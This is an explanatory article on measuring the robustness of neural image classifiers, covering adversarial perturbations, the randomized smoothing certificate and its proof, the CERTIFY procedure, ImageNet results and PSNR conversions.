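# Measuring the robustness of neural classifiers with randomized smoothing certificates and adversarial-perturbation detectors

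## What it means to measure a classifier's robustness

An image classifier is a function that takes the numbers making up a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In a neural classifier, the function is a network of many simple arithmetic steps, and training sets the network's weights using pictures with known labels. Such a network can label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly and still mislabel one of them after a change too faint for a person to see. Its robustness is the extent to which its labels stay the same under such changes. To measure it, a researcher has to decide which changes to consider, how to state their size, and what evidence would show that a label stays the same.

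In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write a classifier as a function *f* that maps a list of *d* pixel values to one of *k* labels. Each pixel in a colour picture has three values, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, and all sizes below are on that scale unless they are in grey levels. One grey level, the smallest step the file can record, is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

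### The panda and the gibbon

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looks unchanged. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the original "panda" and, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), labeled the altered copy "gibbon".

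The recipe takes one step. During training, a network has a cost *J*, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label *y*. The gradient of *J* with respect to the picture *x* gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small move would raise the cost. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same amount ε in its own bad direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

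Here θ stands for the network's weights and η for the perturbation. Goodfellow and his co-authors set ε to 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to a single grey level. An 8-bit file discards smaller differences, so a classifier has no good reason to treat a change of about this size as information about what the picture shows.

### The size of a change

"Small" needs a definition, and the field mostly uses two. Write the perturbation as δ, a list of *d* differences between new and old pixel values. Its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

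$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Suppose a grey picture has three pixels with levels 100, 150 and 200, and a perturbation changes them to 103, 146 and 212. The differences are +3, −4 and +12. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 grey levels, or 13/255 ≈ 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference, 12 grey levels, or 12/255 ≈ 0.047. If all three pixels change by 12 levels instead, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 0.047, but the ℓ2 norm rises to about 0.082.

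An ℓ∞ limit restricts the change in each pixel value separately, by the same amount, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change across all the values. An ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one value by 255 grey levels, ten values by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

Both norms stand in for the requirement that a change not alter what the picture shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the usual definition assumes any change below the limit meets this requirement. They defend the norms anyway, arguing that a precise limit makes robustness computable in principle.

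The significance of a perturbation's norm depends on how many values the image has. Most images used in this field come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane and frog. Each image is 32×32 pixels, which gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 10,000 images for testing, 1,000 from each class. ImageNet is much larger, and the version that classification researchers normally use has 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, and researchers usually crop them to 224×224 pixels, which gives 150,528 values.

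A change of one grey level in every value has an ℓ∞ norm of 1/255 on both datasets. Its ℓ2 norm is √*d*/255, which is 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.52 for an ImageNet image. The same ℓ2 radius therefore allows a smaller change per value on ImageNet when the change is spread evenly over the image. A radius of 1.0 allows about 4.6 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds of a level on ImageNet.

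### Random noise, the worst case and recognising a change

A classifier's robustness to random noise can be expressed as a probability. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines it as the expected share of random changes, drawn from a stated distribution within a stated distance of the input, that leave the label unchanged. The direct way to estimate this share is by sampling, which means adding noise to the input many times, running the classifier each time and counting how often the label stays the same. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the strength of noise in decibels, also describes robustness to random noise when it is used to report how much noise an input tolerates.

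A classifier has worst-case robustness at an input if no perturbation up to a given size changes its answer. A single perturbation that changes the answer is enough to rule this out, however rare it is. The certified radius measures this kind of robustness as the ℓ2 distance around an input within which the answer is guaranteed not to change.

A classifier can withstand random noise yet fail on a smaller perturbation chosen to cause an error. Szegedy and his co-authors compared the two on MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values each. For one network with two hidden layers, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 per value (about 1.8 in ℓ2) caused an error on every training image. Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) was larger, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value (about 2.8 in ℓ2), but the error rate was 0% because the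 direction of the noise was random.

A linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, shows where the gap comes from. Suppose all *d* weights have the same magnitude *m*, some positive and some negative. An adversary who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε*md*, because all the changes add up. Random moves of +ε or −ε mostly cancel, so their average effect is zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. Their typical effect, by the square-root rule for sums of random signs, is only ε*m*√*d*. The adversary's shift is larger by a factor of √*d*, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet.

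Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this for real decision boundaries, the surfaces in pixel space where one label gives way to another. They define the worst case as the shortest perturbation that changes the label:

$$r^*(x) = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x)$$

Let *r*\* be the smallest perturbation that changes the label a classifier gives a picture. Its length is the distance from the picture to the nearest boundary. In a randomly chosen direction, the distance to a label change is, with high probability, of the order of √*d* times the length of *r*\*, where *d* is the input dimension, provided the boundary does not curve too sharply. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, finds the same scaling for two specific kinds of noise. A picture can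 therefore be very close to a boundary and still tolerate a lot of random noise.

An adversary can exploit this even with limited control over the perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues also consider an adversary who must stay inside a randomly chosen subspace of dimension *m* but can pick the worst perturbation there. The factor then falls to √(*d*/*m*). If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the adversary needs a change only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible when the minimum change is.

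Noise trials are therefore a poor way to look for worst cases. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one random draw in a billion, a million draws have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An adversary who can compute gradients can use them to search for the failure instead of relying on random draws.

A method that uses noise can address either question. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label, and a theorem turns the vote into a certified radius. Because the noise is used to answer the worst-case question, Zhao groups smoothing with worst-case methods. The noise is also far larger than the perturbations being studied. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of an image's *d* values has an ℓ2 length near σ√*d*, so at σ = 0.25 it moves an ImageNet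 image by about 97. However, it typically moves the image only about 0.25 towards any one flat boundary.

Another approach is to detect perturbed inputs without trying to correct the classifier's errors on them. A detector is a model or statistic that labels an input as clean or adversarially perturbed. It is often a second network that researchers train on the output of known attacks. The classifier may still return "gibbon" for the panda, but the larger system can reject the flagged picture or pass it to a person. The detection rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the detector flags. It means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

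### Attacks and proofs

Attacks give an upper bound on how many inputs a classifier is robust on in the worst case, and proofs give a lower bound. An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial perturbation within a size limit. Suppose a classifier labels 100 test pictures correctly, and an attack succeeds on 40 of them. Those 40 are not robust at that size. A better search might still succeed on some of the other 60, so 60 is an upper bound on the number of robust pictures and measures robustness only to that attack. Suppose someone then proves, for 35 of the 60, that no perturbation within the limit changes the label. Then 35 is a lower bound, and the true count is between 35 and 60.

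*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "exact bound" for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a given picture. If an attack of size 0.8 succeeds, the exact bound is at most 0.8, and a certified radius of 0.3 shows that it is at least 0.3. A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

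Attacks often fail for reasons other than the classifier's robustness. A defence may, for example, make the network's gradients useless to an attack that follows them, without removing the errors the attack is looking for. Researchers call this gradient masking. The fast gradient sign method is especially easy to defeat this way, and Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors (Goodfellow among them) warn against relying on it alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of defences that researchers published after weak tests and that stronger attacks later broke. The accepted remedy is to test with an attack built with full knowledge of the defence. For a detector, this means a detector-aware attack, which tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. A detection rate measured on particular attacks is also empirical,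 and a new attack can lower it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter divide methods for proving robustness into exact and conservative ones. Exact methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists within the radius, but when the paper was written they had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods scale to larger networks, but they either certify that no such perturbation exists or give no answer, which can happen even when the image is safe. Neither a missing certificate nor a failed attack therefore shows whether a harmful perturbation exists.

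The two kinds of claim also differ in what would refute them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one adversarial example cannot falsify a reported accuracy under attack, because that figure already allows for some failures. But a single counterexample inside a certified radius falsifies the certificate.

A certificate covers only one input, however, and Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof for one set of examples does not extend to examples outside it. *GF-Score* (2026) notes that describing a whole classifier requires aggregating many such local guarantees. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays constant, but not that it is correct, so a classifier that returned "cat" for every picture would have an unlimited radius everywhere. The usual summary is therefore certified accuracy at *r*, the share of test inputs that the classifier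 labels correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*.

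## The 2019 Gaussian smoothing certificate on ImageNet

To prove that a neural classifier is robust, most methods trace how a perturbation could affect the network, layer by layer. By 2019 nobody had made these methods work on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing uses only the labels that the network gives to noisy copies of an image. The guarantee applies to a new classifier built from those labels and does not make the original network more robust.

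### The smoothed classifier

The starting point is a base classifier *f*, an ordinary network that gives each picture *x* a label. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* gives most often when Gaussian noise ε disturbs the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The expression on the right means that each pixel value gets an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The person who builds the classifier chooses the noise level σ and uses the same one for every picture.

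Suppose an adversary has moved a photograph of a panda into a small region of pixel space where *f* returns "gibbon". Adding noise with σ = 0.5 puts nearly all noisy copies of the image far outside that region. If *f* labels 95% of the copies "panda", *g* returns "panda". More generally, shifting an image by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies in each class cannot change much.

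### The radius formula

Call the most frequent class $c_A$, and let $p_A$ be the probability that *f* returns it on a noisy copy. Let $p_B$ be the same probability for the runner-up. The formula also needs the function Φ, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *z*. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* returns $c_A$ at every point *x* + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < *R*, where

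$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

If σ = 0.5 and the classifier assigns 80% of the noisy copies to the top class and 10% to the runner-up, the radius is *R* = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) ≈ 0.53. If the runner-up gets all of the remaining 20%, the radius falls to 0.25 × (0.84 + 0.84) ≈ 0.42.

The theorem holds for any classifier *f*, whatever the network's size or design, even if its output is random. The formula also stays valid with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$. This makes it usable in practice, because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

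For a fixed $p_A$, the certified radius grows in proportion to σ. But with a larger σ, the noise obscures more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes on the noisy copies and $p_A$ falls.

### Proof for two classes

With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$. The standard normal distribution is symmetric about zero, so $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. One proves this by taking the least favourable base classifier that fits the known value of $p_A$ and finding how far the image can move before that classifier's majority class changes.

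Let *X* = *x* + ε be a noisy copy of the original image and *Y* = *x* + δ + ε be a noisy copy of the image after a fixed perturbation δ. We know only that *f* returns $c_A$ on *X* with probability at least $p_A$. We want to show that it returns $c_A$ on *Y* with probability above ½.

Any *f* splits pixel space into a region where it returns $c_A$ and a region where it does not. Imagine an opponent who designs *f* to make the guarantee fail. The opponent's $c_A$ region must contain $p_A$ of the probability of *X*, and it should contain as little as possible of the probability of *Y*. The best points to include are therefore those that are likely under *X* and unlikely under *Y*. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio of the densities at a point *z* is

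$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Only the term δᵀ(*z* − *x*) depends on *z*, and it measures how far *z* lies from *x* in the direction of δ. The ratio rises steadily in that direction. The opponent should therefore fill the $c_A$ region from the opposite end and stop at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

$$A = \left\{ z : \delta^{T}(z-x) \le \sigma\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \right\}$$

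The quantity δᵀε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖δ‖₂, so *X* falls in the region *A* with the required probability, Φ(Φ⁻¹($p_A$)) = $p_A$.

No other region is better for the opponent. Let *t* be the density ratio on the boundary, so that the ratio is at most *t* inside *A* and more than *t* outside. Suppose the opponent cuts a piece with probability *m* under *X* out of *A* and adds an outside piece with the same probability. The cut lowers the region's probability under *Y* by at most *tm*, and the addition raises it by more than *tm*, so every such swap leaves the opponent worse off. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for telling two distributions apart. The worst base classifier consistent with $p_A$ is therefore linear, with a single flat boundary.

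What remains is to compute how that classifier does on the perturbed picture. The centre of *Y* lies a distance ‖δ‖₂ closer to the boundary than the centre of *X*, which gives

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \in A) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above ½ exactly when the expression in brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹($p_A$). That completes the proof.

With $p_A$ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1.0 can reduce the top class's share from 99% to 63% at worst, so $c_A$ still wins. A perturbation of length 1.2 could reduce it to 47%, so $c_A$ is no longer guaranteed to win.

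With more than two classes, the same argument caps the runner-up's probability on the perturbed image at Φ(Φ⁻¹($p_B$) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The top class stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹($p_A$) − ‖δ‖₂/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹($p_B$) + ‖δ‖₂/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the general formula.

### What "tight" means here

Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because nobody can improve it without knowing more about *f*. For any perturbation δ longer than *R*, there is a linear base classifier, like the one in the proof, that matches $p_A$ and $p_B$ but whose smoothed prediction changes under δ. A method that uses only $p_A$ and $p_B$ therefore cannot certify any perturbation beyond *R*. The perturbations it can certify form an ℓ2 ball of radius *R*, which is why Gaussian noise is paired with the ℓ2 norm.

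If the base classifier is linear with two classes, *R* is also the true distance to the nearest error. Smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged. The distance from *x* to its boundary is |*w*ᵀ*x* + *b*|/‖*w*‖₂, where *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant, and *R* equals this distance for every σ. Doubling σ halves Φ⁻¹($p_A$), so the product σΦ⁻¹($p_A$) stays the same.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. In the paper's example, the input is a single pixel value and σ = 1. Let *f* return class −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. At *x* = 0, the noisy input falls outside the interval 54% of the time, so *g* returns class 1 with a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.1. At any other *x*, the noisy input falls outside the interval more often, so *g* returns class 1 everywhere and its true radius is infinite. Widening the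 interval to bring the 54% closer to 50% makes the certified radius arbitrarily small.

A tight bound is thus the best one obtainable from the label counts. For a particular network and image, the distance to the nearest error may be much larger than the bound.

### Two earlier bounds

Smoothing had already produced two valid certificates, both smaller than *R*. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presented the first certified defence that scaled to an ImageNet network. It used the mathematics of differential privacy, which protects individual records in a database by ensuring that changing one record barely changes the distribution of a randomized computation's output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records, and added noise either to the picture or to the output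 of an early layer.

For Gaussian noise and a perturbation δ, differential privacy guarantees that the probability of any outcome rises by at most a factor *e*^β, plus a small amount γ. Applying this once to the top class and once to the runner-up shows that the answer cannot change if

$$p_A > e^{2\beta}\,p_B + (1+e^{\beta})\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = 1.25\exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2\beta^2}{2\|\delta\|_2^2}\right)$$

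The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖₂ that satisfies the condition for some β between 0 and 1.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced differential privacy with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, indexed by an order *a* > 1. Moving the Gaussian cloud by δ creates a divergence of *a*‖δ‖₂²/2σ², and running the noisy pictures through *f* cannot increase it. Li and colleagues then proved a minimum divergence that any change of the top class requires. A perturbation too short to create that much divergence cannot change the answer, which leads to the radius

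$$R_{\text{Li}} = \sup_{a>1}\ \sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{a}\log\left(1-p_A-p_B+2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_A^{1-a}+p_B^{1-a}\big)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}\right)}$$

The three formulas give the following radii when the runner-up gets every noisy copy that the top class does not.

| $p_A$ | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.24σ | 0.67σ | 0.84σ |
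| 0.99 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |

Both earlier proofs use general inequalities that hold for many pairs of distributions, so their bounds are loose. The Neyman–Pearson argument gives a tight bound because it uses the exact shape of two shifted Gaussians. The differential-privacy bound is the loosest. Because β cannot exceed 1, its radius is at most about 0.57σ, even if *f* returns the same label on every noisy copy. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.14, so the bound could not have certified any ImageNet picture at the radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues report for that noise level.

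### PREDICT and CERTIFY

The theorem takes $p_A$ as given, but in practice it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues supply two procedures. PREDICT finds the label that *g* returns, and CERTIFY also finds a radius. Both take a failure probability α, which the paper sets at 0.001 in most experiments, and can abstain.

PREDICT runs *f* on *n* noisy copies and takes the two most frequent labels. It then computes the probability that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the two labels' counts. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies that all fall into two classes, it returns a label at a split of 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. PREDICT returns a label other than *g*(*x*) with probability at most α.

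CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the guess for $c_A$.
2. Run *f* on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because a class that leads in the first sample may lead partly by luck, and counting that sample again would overstate its share. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because the wrong class will rarely get more than half of the 100,000 copies, and CERTIFY abstains when it doesn't.

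For the third step, the paper uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Its lower end is the value of $p_A$ at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. CERTIFY assumes that the runner-up has all the remaining probability instead of estimating $p_B$ separately, which turns the general formula into the two-class one. This usually makes the certified radius only slightly smaller, because Cohen and colleagues found that the copies outside the top class usually go to a single runner-up.

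Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the leading label. The observed share is 0.99, and its lower bound is about 0.9890. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9890) ≈ 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.145. Using the observed share instead would give 1.163, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by about 0.02. Other counts give the following radii at the same noise level.

| Copies with the leading label, of 100,000 | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
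|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.120 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 0.632 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |

The failure probability of 0.001 covers only the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the lower bound on $p_A$ too high. If the bound is correct, no perturbation shorter than *R* changes *g*'s prediction, whatever the adversary knows about the network.

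### The limit that sampling sets

The last row of the table is a ceiling. A network that returned the same label on every possible input would have an infinite radius, but a finite sample cannot show that. If the true probability of the label is *p*, then *n* copies all get it with probability *p*ⁿ. After *n* unanimous copies, the sample rules out only those values of *p* for which *p*ⁿ is below α. The best lower bound is therefore α^(1/*n*), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

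$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

With α = 0.001 and *n* = 100,000, α^(1/*n*) is about 0.99993 and $R_{\max}$ is about 3.81σ. For the noise levels in the ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, $R_{\max}$ is about 0.95, 1.91 and 3.81.

The largest certifiable radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. By this formula, a radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label (the paper gives a rounder figure of about 10⁵), and a radius of 5σ requires about 24 million. At the speed of the ImageNet experiments, classifying 24 million copies of one image would take more than seven hours. Certifying a much larger radius therefore requires a larger σ, which means the base classifier must classify noisier images.

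### Training the base classifier on noise

The certificate is valid no matter how *f* was trained, but it is of little use if *f* misclassifies noisy pictures. At σ = 0.5, the noise vector added to an ImageNet picture is roughly 170 times as long as the radius of 1.145 in the worked example. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean photographs to label such noisy pictures correctly.

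Cohen and colleagues therefore followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same σ that the smoothed classifier would use. They kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss, arguing that reducing it raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that *f* labels a noisy copy correctly. This probability must be high for a good certificate. The bound is the negative of the average loss on noisy copies, and it holds if a smooth function of the network's scores replaces the hard choice of a label.

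They also varied the training noise while holding the smoothing noise at 0.50. Certified accuracy fell when the two noise levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much. They suspected that training directly for certified accuracy would work better than their training method.

### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, as the base classifier for each noise level, which took about three days on four graphics cards. They then ran CERTIFY on every hundredth picture in the ImageNet validation set, 500 in all. Each picture took 110 seconds because the network had to process 100,000 noisy copies of it. At that rate, the full set of 50,000 pictures would have taken about 64 days per noise level.

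The paper's appendix gives these percentages for certified accuracy at *r*:

| Noise level σ | Sampling ceiling | *r* = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The results usually quoted from the paper are certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Each comes from a different classifier, the best of three at that radius. The classifier that reaches 49% at 0.5 certifies no images at 1.0, while the one used for 3.0 labels only 44% of unperturbed images correctly. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. Later work has certified more images and reduced the sampling required.

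The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. At σ = 0.25, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 must be zero for any network. The ceiling also reveals a mistake in the summary table at the front of the paper, which pairs radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50, a certified accuracy of 19% and a standard accuracy of 57%. At σ = 0.50, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 1.91. The appendix shows a certified accuracy at radius 2.0 of 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00, so the row should list σ = 1.00 and its standard accuracy of 44%.

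The percentages are uncertain for two reasons. First, CERTIFY may return a false radius for any one picture, with probability at most 0.001. With the paper's correction for this, the 49% becomes at least 48%, with 99.9% confidence. Second, and more important, the percentages come from only 500 pictures. As an estimate for all of ImageNet, 49% has a 95% margin of error of about four points, so the difference between 49% and 46% at radius 0.5 is too small to show which noise level is better at that radius.

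For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained a network of the same design on clean images and attacked it with DeepFool, which searches for small ℓ2 perturbations. The attack gave an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy, and the smoothed classifiers' certified accuracy was well above that bound.

Older certificates could handle networks of the size used for CIFAR-10, which allowed a comparison with smoothing. The strongest of these was a method by Wong and colleagues that trains a network together with a proof of its robustness. With the same small network design, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and with a 110-layer network it certified more at every radius. However, smoothing's guarantees hold with 99.9% probability, while those of Wong and colleagues' method are deterministic.

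The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43% at radius 0.5 and 22% at 1.0, below the ImageNet figures of 49% and 37%, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Image size is probably part of the reason, though the datasets and networks also differ in many other ways. A large image stays recognisable under noise that would make a small one unrecognisable. The paper quantifies this effect for an image with twice the height and width. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels shrinks it to the smaller size and halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier for small images can therefore handle the large ones at twice the noise level, which doubles its certified radius. Because the large image has four times as many values, the doubled radius allows the same change per value as the original radius does for the small image.

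### Abstention on clean pictures

Anyone who needs only a label can use PREDICT, which is much cheaper. The paper reports its performance on clean ImageNet pictures at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies per picture | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, a prediction takes 0.15 seconds. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 lowers the abstention rate by 11 percentage points, of which four become correct answers and seven become wrong ones. *g* therefore misclassifies most of the pictures on which PREDICT abstains, and using only 100 copies loses little accuracy. The abstention rates apply only to clean pictures, and an adversary can raise them with a perturbation shorter than *R*.

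PREDICT reaches 69%, while CERTIFY reaches 67% at radius 0 with the same noise level. One reason may be that PREDICT returns the leading class when it is clearly ahead of the runner-up, even with 40% of the copies, while CERTIFY abstains unless the leading class has more than half.

### Attacks just outside the radius

Because a neural network is not linear, its nearest error may lie well beyond *R*. Cohen and colleagues measured this gap by attacking the σ = 0.25 ImageNet classifier. For images that it classified correctly with a certified radius *R*, this time computed with α = 0.01, they searched for an adversarial perturbation of length up to 1.5*R* and then up to 2*R*.

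The attack was a form of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. It took 20 steps of length 0.1. At each step, it averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies, because a single copy gives little information about *g*.

The attack succeeded on 17% of the images at 1.5*R* and on 53% at 2*R*. For about half of the images, the certified radius is therefore more than half the distance to the nearest error, so no better proof could double it. For the other 47%, the nearest error may lie beyond 2*R*, or the attack may have missed a closer one. The attack maximised the average loss as a proxy for the class counts that determine what *g* returns, and the paper leaves stronger attacks on smoothed classifiers to others.

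## Expressing noise tolerance in decibels

The noise level σ and the certified radius *R* in randomized smoothing are hard to compare directly, because σ is a typical change per pixel value and *R* is a distance computed over the whole picture. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses both in decibels (dB). Engineers normally use it to report how much compression or transmission has damaged a picture, but it can also express how much noise a picture tolerates before a classifier changes its label.

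Researchers rarely report classifier robustness in decibels. Cohen and colleagues give noise levels and ℓ2 radii, and *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) also defines its radius as an ℓ2 distance. Papers on adversarial attacks report PSNR, but usually to show how visible a perturbation is. For example, Tran, Bui and colleagues use it in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) as one of four measures of whether people would notice their attack. The conversions below apply to any published σ or ℓ2 radius.

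### From squared error to decibels

PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value, MAX, with the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change per pixel value:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, MAX is 1 and the PSNR formula becomes −10 log₁₀ MSE. A lower PSNR means more noise, so a classifier that keeps its label down to a lower PSNR tolerates more noise. Doubling the change to every pixel lowers the PSNR by 6 dB, and multiplying it by ten lowers the PSNR by 20 dB. Compressed 8-bit photographs typically have a PSNR between 30 and 50 dB.

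For example, the pixels of the three-pixel grey image from the first section change by +3, −4 and +12 grey levels. The mean square of these changes is 169/3 ≈ 56.3, so the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255²/56.3) ≈ 30.6 dB.

For Gaussian noise, the expected squared change in each value is σ². As long as nothing cuts off values below 0 or above 1, this gives

$$\text{PSNR}_{\text{noise}} \approx -20\log_{10}\sigma$$

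The formula is approximate because the mean square of the noise varies slightly between draws. Each picture has thousands of values, so the PSNR of a single draw typically varies by only about 0.1 dB on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 dB on ImageNet.

For a perturbation of ℓ2 size *R* in *d* dimensions, the squared changes add up to *R*², so the MSE is *R*²/*d* and

$$\text{PSNR}_R = 10\log_{10} d - 20\log_{10} R$$

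Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, derive the same relation for single-channel images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and invert it to turn a minimum PSNR into a limit on the perturbation. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this limit is $R = \sqrt{d}\cdot 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$, so a PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to an ℓ2 size of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 3.88 on ImageNet.

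A certified radius of *R* thus guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under every perturbation whose PSNR is above $\text{PSNR}_R$. The conversion requires an MSE averaged over all three colour values of every pixel. *On the computation of PSNR for a set of images or video* points out that some researchers compute PSNR from the brightness channel alone, and those figures cannot be converted to *R*.

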